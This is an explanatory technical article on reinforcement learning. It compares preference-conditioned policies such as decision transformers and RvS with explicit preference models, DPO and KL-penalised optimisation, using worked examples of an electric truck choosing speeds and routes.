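# Preference-conditioned policies and explicit preference models

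## What is a preference-conditioned policy, and what is the alternative?

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A preference-conditioned policy takes a second input that specifies what the user wants, such as a number to aim for, a set of weights, a label or a phrase. Changing that input changes the behaviour without retraining. The better-known alternative is to build a separate model that scores behaviour by how well it matches people's preferences, and then look for a policy that scores highly. Both approaches belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical feedback.

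An electric truck that travels faster uses more electricity but less of the driver's paid time. A haulier with an urgent load will weigh these two costs differently from one with a slack timetable. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, trained a single policy that takes such weights as an input and drives a simulated 44-tonne electric truck. On about 3 km of empty motorway, one setting of the weights produced an average speed of 19.0 metres per second (about 69 km/h), at a cost of €1.63 in energy and €2.20 in driver's time. Another produced 23.0 metres per second (about 83 km/h), at a cost of €2.35 in energy and €1.80 in driver's time.

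Which drive is better depends on how much the user cares about the driver's time relative to energy. If time has weight w and energy has weight 1 − w, the faster drive has the lower weighted total when w is above about 0.64, and the slower drive does below that.

### The basic terms

At each step the policy receives a state and returns an action. The truck's state includes its own speed and lane, the gap to the vehicle ahead, and the relative positions and speeds of nearby traffic. The truck has eight possible actions, including raising its desired speed by one metre per second and moving one lane to the left. A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states and actions over a whole drive.

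A reward is a number attached to each step. Pathare and colleagues use three rewards, all in euros: income for arriving minus a large penalty for a collision, the driver's wage for that step as a negative number, and the electricity bill, also negative. A weighted sum combines the three into one reward. The return is the total reward over the trajectory, often with later rewards counting a little less. For a user with w = 0.8, the fast drive has a return of −1.91 and the slow drive −2.09, excluding the arrival income that both drives earn.

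The weights can trade off only what the rewards measure, and extreme weights may produce a useless policy. Two of the energy-saving policies in the same experiment used very little electricity but moved at under two metres per second and ran out of time before reaching the target.

The value of a state is the average return a policy gets from that state onwards. The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds that average. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, write it as A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V is the value of state s and Q is the expected return after taking action a there. If the choice of cruising speed is one action, and the drivers in a log of past drives chose between the two speeds by tossing a coin, the value at the start is about −2.00 for the user with w = 0.8. Going fast then has an advantage of +0.09 and going slow −0.09.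 The signs swap for a user who weighs time and energy equally, so whether an action in the same log is good depends on the user's preferences.

Behaviour cloning is supervised imitation, in which the policy learns to predict what the recorded driver did in each state. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better than the recorded behaviour using only a fixed log. Because the learner cannot test a doubtful action, offline methods usually include some mechanism that keeps the policy close to the data (*You Can't Count on Luck*, 2022). The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the log. In this example, it is the policy of the coin-tossing drivers.

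### Scoring behaviour with a separate model

Unlike the truck's costs, most preferences don't come with a price. Nobody has a formula for the value in euros of a ride that feels unhurried, but most passengers could watch two clips and pick the one they liked better. Explicit preference modelling starts from such judgements and works in two stages.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work with modern neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. A network then learned a reward that fit their answers. Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can sit through. Because the network supplied the reward, people had to give feedback on less than 1%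 of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the model means adjusting r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) summed over all comparisons.

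For the user with w = 0.8, the two truck drives differ in return by 0.176. If we put this difference into the formula unscaled, it predicts that the user would pick the fast drive only 54% of the time. Multiplying all the rewards by ten raises the prediction to 85%. The scale of a fitted reward therefore reflects how consistently people choose. Its zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to both clips' returns doesn't change the difference.

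People also make mistakes, and the formula allows for almost none when one clip is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. The usual preference model also adds up a clip's rewards with equal weight on every moment, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. A passenger who has just been through a near miss does not judge a ride that way. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lets the reward depend on everything in the clip so far and learns how much weight to give each moment. It is still an explicit preference model, because it assigns a reward to every recorded step and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses those rewards.

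That hand-over begins the second stage, in which an algorithm searches for a policy with a high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective that is standard for language models, where x is a prompt and y an answer:

maximise the average of r(x,y), minus β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy, normally the model before this stage. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on behaviour similar to what people judged. It also keeps the answers varied.

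The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With the coin-tossing drivers as the reference and w = 0.8 again, the best policy under this objective goes fast 54% of the time when β is 1, 85% when β is 0.1 and more than 99% when β is 0.02. When the penalty is weak, a small difference in predicted reward almost completely determines the policy's choice, which is fine if the reward model is right about that difference.

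### Imitation with one more input

Conditioning uses neither the scoring model nor the search. Kumar and colleagues start from the observation that a mediocre trajectory is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result, even though it is a poor example of how to do well. If each recorded action is labeled with the result that followed, the whole log can serve as demonstration data, including the bad drives.

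*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) expresses many such methods in one formula. Behaviour cloning maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded data, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in state s. Conditioning uses the same loss but adds an input ω, so it maximises the sum of log π(a | s, ω).

During training, the algorithm sets ω for each recorded step in hindsight, using what happened later in that trajectory as if it had been the aim. At run time, the user sets ω to the result they want. On the truck log, plain cloning learns the coin toss and drives fast half the time, whoever the customer is. A conditioned policy with ω set to "€1.80 of driver's time" drives fast almost always, because every recorded drive with that outcome was a fast one. If ω is set to €1.00, which matches nothing in the log, the training loss doesn't constrain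 what the policy does.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, states the shared principle as "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed". This also describes fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers, though that practice is seldom called conditioning. In its basic form, conditioning does not estimate values or compute a gradient of the expected return, and its loss does not favour good results over bad ones. The policy learns which actions go with which outcomes, so the improvement has to come from how the input is set.

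That input can take several forms:

- A target return. The decision transformer, a sequence model that predicts actions, takes the return-to-go, meaning the sum of rewards still to come, as *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. Emmons and colleagues use the average reward over the remaining steps, or in some tasks a goal state, such as a location to reach.
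- A preference vector, such as 0.8 for time and 0.2 for energy. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, trained policies on logged demonstrations by other agents together with those agents' preferences, and fed in both the vector and a return.
- A quality label with two values, better and worse. In *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, an action counts as positive if its estimated advantage lies above the 70th percentile of the data.
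- A learned code. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, train an encoder that turns each trajectory into a vector z, and a policy that reproduces the trajectory when given z. Human comparisons then serve to find the best code, and the policy runs with that one. Unlike a preference vector, the code has no entries that a haulier could set by hand.
- Text. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, put a special marker in front of a robot's written instruction when training on the trajectories that the user liked best, and left the instruction plain for the broader set.

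The forms overlap. *ROVE*'s quality label, for instance, reaches the policy as a few words added to the instruction.

### Three designs that are easy to confuse

A method without a separate reward model does not necessarily use conditioning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, has no separate reward model but works quite differently from conditioning.

Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the penalised objective above. The best policy under that objective has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x,y)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

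−log sigmoid(β log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. This is attractive because, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, a reliable reward model is hard to train and a poor one can make the policy worse. But DPO still optimises the same objective as the two-stage method, and a haulier whose priorities change would need new comparisons and more training.

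| Design | What training fits | How to change the preference later |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model plus optimisation | A reward model, then a policy that scores well on it | Change the reward and optimise again |
| Direct training on comparisons (DPO) | One policy, from preferred and rejected pairs | Collect new comparisons and train again |
| Conditioning | One policy that imitates data with a preference input attached | Set the input to another value |

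The table gives each design in its plain form, but real systems mix them. The truck policy takes a preference vector and is described as preference-conditioned, yet it learned by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward, with different weights in different episodes. The car in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) learned the same way. It accepts weights for speed, efficiency, comfort and aggressiveness while it drives. In simulated towns, its average speed rose with the weight on speed and fell with the weight on comfort. Both vehicles accept preferences at run time, but neither learned by imitation, which is the source of conditioning's guarantees and failures. The policies of Zhu and colleagues were trained by imitation.

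A reward model can also be adjustable. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes one whose outputs change according to example comparisons supplied at run time.

Rho and colleagues ran all three designs on the same simulated robot tasks with equal numbers of human labels. When the aim was to move the robot far from its initial behavior, their conditioned policy produced the largest shift on two of the three tasks. The reward-model method produced the largest shift on the third, using about twice as many practice runs as the conditioned policy. On all three tasks, DPO produced a smaller shift than the conditioned policy. Three tasks are too few for a general ranking, but they show that the choice of design can change the result even with the same number of human labels.

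In hybrid methods, a learned model labels the data, and the policy learns to imitate the data with those labels as input. The more effective variant of Kumar and colleagues' 2019 method conditioned on advantage, which required fitting a separate value function. *π∗0.6* (2025), a robot model that acts on camera images and written instructions, also has a value function trained alongside it and takes a two-valued advantage label as input. The policy in such a system still learns by supervised imitation, but it depends on the accuracy of the labeling model. If that model rates a bad action as good, the policy learns to produce that action whenever the input is set to "good".

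## How does a decision transformer take a preference as input?

A decision transformer takes the preference as a number called the return-to-go, which is the total reward the user wants from the current step to the end of the episode. The model receives this number along with the states and actions, and predicts the action that accompanied a similar return-to-go in the recorded data. Later designs add a vector of weights for users who have several objectives.

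### Where the idea came from

Most reinforcement learning predicts rewards and then looks for actions that lead to high ones. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, instead proposed giving the agent the desired reward as an input and having it output an action. Supervised learning on past experience, including accidental successes, is then enough to train the agent.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, made this into a working algorithm. Their agents follow commands of the form "obtain this much reward in this many steps". In one small example, action a1 gives a reward of 2 from the starting state and leads to a second state, where the only action gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Action a2 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode at once. The agent should therefore choose a2 when commanded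 to obtain a return of 1 in one step, and a1 when commanded to obtain it in two.

With more data, the same count gives a probability:

P(action | state, command) = (matching segments that begin with the action) / (all matching segments)

A matching segment is a piece of a recorded trajectory that starts in the given state and has the length and total reward that the command specifies. Counting these segments is slow, and most commands have no exact match in the data, so a neural network learns to approximate the ratio.

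Kumar and colleagues developed their reward-conditioned policies at the same time and ran into a recurring problem in this literature. If the target is appended to a long state as a single number, it can end up with very little influence on the action after training. They found that multiplying a learned representation of the target into every intermediate layer of the network worked substantially better.

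Both groups alternated between training and collecting new data. Srivastava and colleagues drew each new target return between the mean of the best recorded returns and one standard deviation above it, so the agent kept trying for slightly more than it had usually achieved. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used a fixed log instead of collecting new data, and replaced the small network with a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

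### The algorithm, on a four-step drive

A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens, each represented by a vector. Training a decision transformer takes five steps:

1. For every recorded step, add up the rewards from that step to the end. This gives the return-to-go R.
2. Write the trajectory as R1, s1, a1, R2, s2, a2 and so on, with a return, a state and an action for each step.
3. Turn each item into a vector, using a separate learned map for returns, states and actions, and add a vector that encodes the time step.
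4. Feed in the most recent K steps, which make 3K tokens. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the action at the position of the state.
5. Compare the prediction with the recorded action and adjust the model to reduce the error.

The sequence contains returns-to-go instead of rewards because the action should depend on the future return the user wants, which past rewards alone don't specify. The model could also learn to predict the next state and return, but Chen and colleagues found that this didn't improve performance.

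Suppose a truck covers four stretches of road. On each one the driver goes fast, for a reward of 2, or slow, for a reward of 1. In one logged drive, the driver goes fast, slow, slow, fast. The rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so the returns-to-go are 6, 4, 3 and 2. The training sequence is 6, s1, fast, 4, s2, slow, 3, s3, slow, 2, s4, fast.

Now suppose that the log contains each of the 16 possible drives once, and a user asks for a return of 7. Four drives score 7, and three of them begin fast. A model that fits the log perfectly therefore goes fast with probability 3/4. After each action, the algorithm subtracts the reward received from the target and feeds in what is left:

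| Stretch | Return-to-go fed in | Probability of fast | Action drawn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3/4 | fast | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2/3 | slow | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | fast | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | fast | 2 |

The drive scores 7, as requested. Once the truck has gone slowly on one stretch, it can meet the remaining target only by going fast on every stretch left, so the probability of going fast rises to 1. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on the same log would go fast half the time and score 6 on average.

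The subtraction is essential. If the input stayed at 7 after the first stretch, the model's target would be 7 points in the remaining three stretches, where a driver can score at most 6. Nothing in the log matches that target, just as nothing matches the €1.00 target in the earlier example or a target of 9 at the start.

The example favours the method in two ways. First, its rewards involve no chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* explains that when rewards depend on chance, a high target can pick out lucky drives instead of good decisions. Second, the example has only two speeds. For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues train with squared error, which pushes the model towards the average of the matching actions. On the first stretch, that average would be three-quarters of the way from slow to fast, a speed no driver in the log chose.

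Chen and colleagues' model averaged 74.7 on simulated running robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert. Behaviour cloning averaged 46.4, and conservative Q-learning, a leading value-based method that deliberately underestimates the value of actions, averaged 63.9.

The advantage was much larger on a task with a long delay between cause and reward. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and earns a reward at a door in a third room only if it picked up the key. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, while conservative Q-learning succeeded 13.3% of the time. The return-to-go attaches information about the reward directly to the moment when the agent picked up the key, so the decision transformer doesn't have to pass that information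 back through the intervening steps, as a value-based method does.

### How the number changes the action

Joseph's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* analyzes a very small decision transformer with one layer and a context of a single time step. The agent moves on a grid with a green square and randomly moving obstacles. It earns up to 1 for reaching the square and −1 for hitting a wall or an obstacle. With a target return of 0.9, it avoided obstacles and went to the square. With a target of 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the square and survived to the end. With a target of −1, it stayed away from the square and no longer avoided obstacles.

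This model computes its action from the state token, so the return can affect the action only through attention, which moves information between tokens. Joseph found that information from the return token made the agent more likely to move forward. When an object stood directly ahead, one attention component drew on the state token instead, which suppressed forward movement. When Joseph disabled that component, the agent ran into obstacles even with a target of 0.9. Joseph presents this as a proof of concept, and it concerns one tiny model, but it shows that changing a single number can switch the agent between distinct behaviours.

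### Does it need a transformer?

Emmons and colleagues replaced the transformer with a plain network of two hidden layers that receives only the current state and a target. The return target is an average, calculated by dividing the return-to-go by the number of steps left before the time limit. On the truck drive, a return-to-go of 7 with four stretches left gives a target of 1.75.

They tested the network on three groups of D4RL tasks. The locomotion tasks use simulated running robots, the maze tasks require a four-legged robot to reach a given location, and the kitchen tasks require a robot arm to complete several chores. The averages below are on the same 0 to 100 scale. "Best trajectories" means the top 10% by return, except in the maze tasks, where it means all the successful ones.

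| Method | Locomotion | Maze | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 39.6 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| Cloning the best trajectories | 56.2 | 41.4 | 36.7 |
| Decision transformer | 57.0 | 19.8 | not run |
| Small network, return as input | 54.7 | 25.6 | 1.0 |
| Small network, goal as input | not run | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 63.0 | 50.6 | 48.2 |

On locomotion, the small network came within about two points of the decision transformer, so most of the benefit there comes from the return input rather than the architecture. The choice of input mattered far more in the kitchen tasks, where the same network scored 1.0 when given a target return and 54.0 when given a goal state with all the chores done. The goal version has an advantage, though, because someone has to know what earns the reward in order to specify the goal.

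The locomotion column also suggests that the benefit of conditioning is modest, since asking for a high return did about as well as cloning only the best 10% of the data. Chen and colleagues found the same on their D4RL tasks, where cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7 and the decision transformer 56.1. But on Atari games, where they had much less data, cloning the top 10% scored 2.5 at Pong and the decision transformer scored 106.1 (100 is a professional player), so the discarded trajectories evidently contained something worth learning. A clone of the best drives also has no input to set, so it is of no use to somebody who wants a different trade-off.

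The transformer does seem to matter on Atari. When Chen and colleagues cut its context to a single time step, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout, even though each state already included several recent frames. They suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the policies in the data it is imitating. Emmons and colleagues did not test Atari, so their results are compatible with these. A small network is enough for some tasks but probably not for others.

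Even the small network needs to be fairly big. Emmons and colleagues used layers of 1,024 units, and their best networks were generally larger than is usual in imitation learning. This makes sense because a conditioned policy has to represent bad and mediocre behaviour as well as good behaviour. They suggest that earlier results may have been disappointing because the networks were too small. The settings are hard to get right, however, because the supervised loss doesn't reliably predict how well the policy will act. In the kitchen tasks, networks with almost the same prediction error on held-out data differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

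### Several objectives at once

A single return-to-go can express how well to do, but not a preference such as "save energy, even if it takes longer", because very different drives may have the same total. Zhu and colleagues extended both architectures to handle such preferences. Their MODT(P) is a decision transformer, and MORvS(P) is a small network like that of Emmons and colleagues. The P stands for the preference vector, written ω here.

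The return-to-go becomes a vector too, with one entry per objective. Since energy and speed come in different units, Zhu and colleagues rescale each entry by the range in the dataset:

normalised return = (return − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

In the earlier motorway example, the fast drive took less of the driver's time and the slow drive used less energy. If the log holds only those two drives, the fast one has a normalised return of 1 for time and 0 for energy, and the slow one has 0 and 1. The models receive each normalised return multiplied by the user's weight for that objective, which made training slightly more stable. For a user who puts 0.8 on time and 0.2 on energy, the fast drive becomes (0.8, 0) and the slow drive (0, 0.2).

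Zhu and colleagues got the best results by attaching the preference vector ω to every state, action and return before the transformer's first layer. When they gave ω its own token instead, the predicted actions correlated only weakly with the preferences. MORvS(P) does not take a sequence as input, so it joins the preference, the state and the average returns-to-go into one input.

One likely reason a separate token has little effect is that the return vector already reveals much of the preference. A trajectory with a high return for speed and a low one for energy probably came from an agent that valued speed. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues with a simulated running robot supports this. They measured performance by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that a policy's best trade-offs match or beat. Replacing a single weighted return with a return vector raised the hypervolume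 from 4.43 to 5.59 million for a decision transformer without any preference input, but only from 5.70 to 5.73 million for one with the preference attached to every token.

### Which returns to ask for

With one objective, users of these models commonly ask for a return near the top of the range. Doing this for every objective fails when the objectives conflict. For the truck log, it would mean asking for normalised returns of 1 and 1, which is a drive that matches the fast drive on driver's time (€1.80) and the slow drive on energy (€1.63). No recorded drive achieved both, and probably none could. The model would be operating outside its training data, as in the example of the four-stretch truck with a target of 9.

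Zhu and colleagues therefore fit a linear regression that predicts the return vector from the preference vector ω. At run time the user supplies only ω, and the regression gives a starting target that agents with similar preferences reached. They fit it only to expert trajectories, because weaker ones would make the targets lower than what is possible.

Fitting a straight line makes a strong assumption and requires a log with many different trade-offs. With only the two truck drives, labelled with time weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the regression would predict normalised returns of 0.5 and 0.5 for a weight of 0.65, which neither drive achieved. In the experiments, each dataset had 50,000 trajectories with preferences spread over the feasible range, and both models came close to the trade-offs of the policies that generated the data.

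### Does the achieved return match the target?

A target return is useful as a preference only if changing it changes the result, and early evidence on this was mixed. Chen and colleagues reported that target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they tested, and almost identical on some. But when Emmons and colleagues trained a network on a dataset that combined the trajectories of a mediocre policy and an expert one, a target of 100 led to a return of about 70, and a target of 110 led to about 105. The network could reproduce either policy but nothing in between. The researchers had to tune the target for each task, which requires trial runs that a purely offline learner cannot make.

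In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured the problem across nine D4RL locomotion datasets. They varied the target over the range of returns, ran the policy 30 times at each target, and calculated the root mean squared gap between target and achieved scores. For the standard decision transformer, the gap averaged 21.39 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

In some of the cases behind that figure, the input has almost no effect. On the "medium" dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the decision transformer scores 42.6. A policy that scored 42.6 whatever the target would have an error of about 29.8 if the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The measured error was 29.2. This is partly to be expected, because a single policy of middling skill produced all of that data, which left little variety to learn from. But the error was also close to that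 of a constant policy on HalfCheetah data from an agent's whole training history, where Chen and colleagues had reported an almost perfect match to the target. The two papers may have tested different ranges of targets.

Yang and Zhang's remedy, Q-ALIGN DT, adds a second term to the training loss. The algorithm shifts the return inputs up or down by a random amount and computes the action again. A learned Q function, which estimates the expected return of each action, then rates both versions. If the higher target produced the lower-rated action, the loss increases by the absolute difference between the ratings:

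|Q(s, action at shifted target) − Q(s, action at original target)|

The term is zero if the order is right. It enforces only the order because Q functions fitted to a fixed log often give the wrong size for a difference. The model also has an extra convolutional layer, which helps, but even without that layer the error was well below the decision transformer's.

The table compares Q-ALIGN DT with the plain decision transformer and with QT and QCS, two earlier methods that train a return-conditioned model to choose actions with high Q values. The scores are averages over the nine datasets.

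| Method | Score when aiming high | Gap between target and result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.39 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.22 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.81 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.01 |

QT and QCS score well but follow their target returns poorly, because their training favours high-value actions even when the user asks for a lower return. This is harmless if the user always wants the maximum. Q-ALIGN DT improved both score and target tracking on average, although the competing method RADT, which has additional attention layers for the return, tracked the target more closely on two of the nine datasets.

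The same Q-ALIGN DT model could also run at a requested speed without further training. Yang and Zhang converted each speed into a return target by linear interpolation and scored how closely the runner matched the requested speed, with scores closer to zero indicating a better match. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142.3 and the decision transformer scored −764.6. A method trained on the speed task, with expert examples as prompts, scored −38.6. Like the hybrid methods described earlier, Q-ALIGN DT depends on the accuracy of a learned value model.

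*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the return should be a token at all. A return is one number, while a state may contain dozens, yet each takes up one position in the sequence. The paper's SlimDT merges the return into the state representation, either before or after the transformer, and leaves only states and actions in the sequence. This makes the sequence a third shorter. Because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, it falls in theory to 4/9 of the original, not counting the merging step.

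SlimDT averaged 82.6 on the nine locomotion datasets, against 76.2 for the decision transformer, and did worse on only one. It averaged 53.1 against 32.2 on six datasets for a simulated robot hand. The 53.1 is somewhat generous because it uses the best version of the merging step for each dataset. The best single version averaged 48.3.

Performance again depended heavily on how the return was fed into the model. Appending the raw number to the state failed, while first expanding it into a vector of 64 numbers worked reasonably well. But Wang and colleagues measured only scores and computing requirements. They did not vary the target return to see whether the achieved return followed it, so their results don't show whether SlimDT gives users better control.

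## When does conditioning give the same policy as optimising a preference model?

For a single decision, conditioning on the label "good" gives exactly the same policy as maximising reward with a KL penalty, if the reward is the logarithm of each action's chance of being good and the penalty strength β is 1. Increasing the guidance weight, an exponent that strengthens the label's effect at run time, is equivalent to lowering β. However, labels from pairwise comparisons limit how far one round of imitation can move the policy, and the equivalence requires further assumptions for a sequence of decisions.

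### Two formulas for one policy

Suppose a haulier's log covers three routes. Drivers took route A for 50% of deliveries, route B for 30% and route C for 20%. Customers rated 20% of the route A deliveries as good, 50% of those by route B and 80% of those by route C. Out of every 100 deliveries, then, 10 were good and went by A, 15 were good and went by B, and 16 were good and went by C, which makes 41 good deliveries in all. A policy that has learned what drivers did on good deliveries takes route A with probability 10/41, or about 0.24, route B with probability 0.37 and route C with probability 0.39. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

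P(a | good) = reference(a) × P(good | a) / P(good)

Here reference(a) is the behaviour policy's probability of action a. If the ratings depend only on the route, the new policy receives a good rating 54% of the time, up from 41%.

In this ideal case, training on every delivery with the label as an input recovers the same probabilities as discarding the bad deliveries and cloning the rest.

The KL-penalised optimum from the derivation of DPO has a similar form:

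optimum(a) = reference(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If r(a) = log P(good | a) and β = 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, Z equals P(good), and the two formulas are identical.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the natural way to understand the penalty is to treat the reference policy as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the optimal policy as the updated belief. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the unpenalised case as an infinitely strong update.

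The logarithm matters because the reward an engineer would more naturally choose, 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, produces a different policy. The expected reward of a route is then P(good | a) itself. With β = 1, this gives the three routes probabilities of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, and a success rate of only 47%. Conditioning also assigns zero probability to a route that has never earned a good rating, while the 0-or-1 reward only makes it less likely.

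The same logarithm appears in the training gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that averaging the gradient over successful attempts alone gives the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of success. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows the gradient of p. On a single task, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only by a factor of 1/p. Across many tasks, the difference is large. If every task counts equally, training on successes weights the gradient of p 50 times as heavily for a task with a 1% success rate as for one with a 50% success rate, while ordinary reinforcement learning weights them equally.

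Russo shows that when a policy is trained to imitate its own successes, the first gradient step is a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm for policy optimisation, up to the step size. The whole procedure is REINFORCE if the learner collects new data after every step. If it keeps training on the old successes, it instead moves toward the fixed target given by Bayes' rule.

### The guidance weight

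A model that can run both with and without the label knows two probabilities for each action, P(a | good) and reference(a). Their ratio shows how strongly the label favours the action, and the guidance weight w is an exponent on that ratio:

guided(a) ∝ reference(a) × (P(a | good) / reference(a))^w

By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(good | a) / P(good). The guided policy is therefore proportional to reference(a) × P(good | a)^w, which is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward log P(good | a) with β = 1/w. For the three routes:

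| w | Equivalent β | Route A | Route B | Route C | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

A weight w of 0 gives behaviour cloning and a weight of 1 gives plain conditioning. The user can change w after training, which is a practical advantage because an optimiser normally needs β to be set beforehand. The meaning of β varies between papers. In *π∗0.6*, β is the exponent itself, so a larger β means a stronger push away from the reference policy.

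Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, prove a more general result, which underlies their robot-control method CFGRL. Multiplying each action's probability under any policy by a non-negative weight that never falls as the action's advantage rises, then rescaling, gives a new policy whose expected return is at least as high as the old one's. P(good | a)^w is such a weight for every w ≥ 0 if better actions are at least as likely to be labelled good, so in theory no amount of guidance reduces expected return below the original policy's.

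The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact sampling, and guidance magnifies errors in both. Suppose an action is no better than average, so its true ratio is 1, but the network estimates 2. With w = 3, the policy gives that action eight times the weight it should have. Optimising a reward model magnifies errors in the same way. If the model overrates the action by log 2 and β is 1/3, the error is again eightfold. Neither approach is inherently safer at a given strength, because the risk depends on how large each model's errors are on the actions that matter.

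Sampling is a separate problem for diffusion models, which produce an action or an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. These models apply guidance at every step. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that the distributions guidance follows at the noisy steps differ from those produced by adding noise to the reweighted distribution, so the samples don't come exactly from the distribution in the formula. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds the same kind of mismatch in models that fill in hidden tokens, at every guidance strength beyond plain conditioning. For both kinds of model, w = 1/β is an approximation. It is exact for a choice among three routes, because a program can calculate the three probabilities directly.

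The exponent has no effect when the state and action fully determine the label. Frans and colleagues, for example, label an action 1 if its estimated advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so P(good | a) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. They point this out, yet they found that changing w could still improve performance. Inexact learning or sampling might explain the gain, but w = 1/β doesn't describe the weight's effect in that system.

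### Why imitating winners at most doubles a probability

The simplest way to condition on human comparisons is to label the winner of each pair "good" and the loser "bad". If both items in a pair are independent draws from the reference policy, an action can enter the winning set in two ways, as the first item or as the second. Its share of the winners is therefore:

P(a | winner) = 2 × reference(a) × (average probability that a beats a random draw)

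The average on the right is at most 1, so conditioning on "winner" can at most double the probability of any action. Bayes' rule gives the same bound. It multiplies the action's original probability by P(good | action) / P(good), which is at most 2 because exactly half of all items win, so P(good) = 1/2.

Take the three routes again, with a judge who always prefers C to B and B to A. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities for the best of n draws. An action's probability is the chance that all n draws are no better than that action, minus the chance that all n are strictly worse. For pairs, this gives 0.5² = 0.25 for A, 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39 for B and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for C. A policy that imitates the winners therefore takes C only 36% of the time, even though the judge always prefers it.

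A reward model fitted to the same comparisons has no such cap. As β shrinks, the optimiser's probability of taking C approaches 1.

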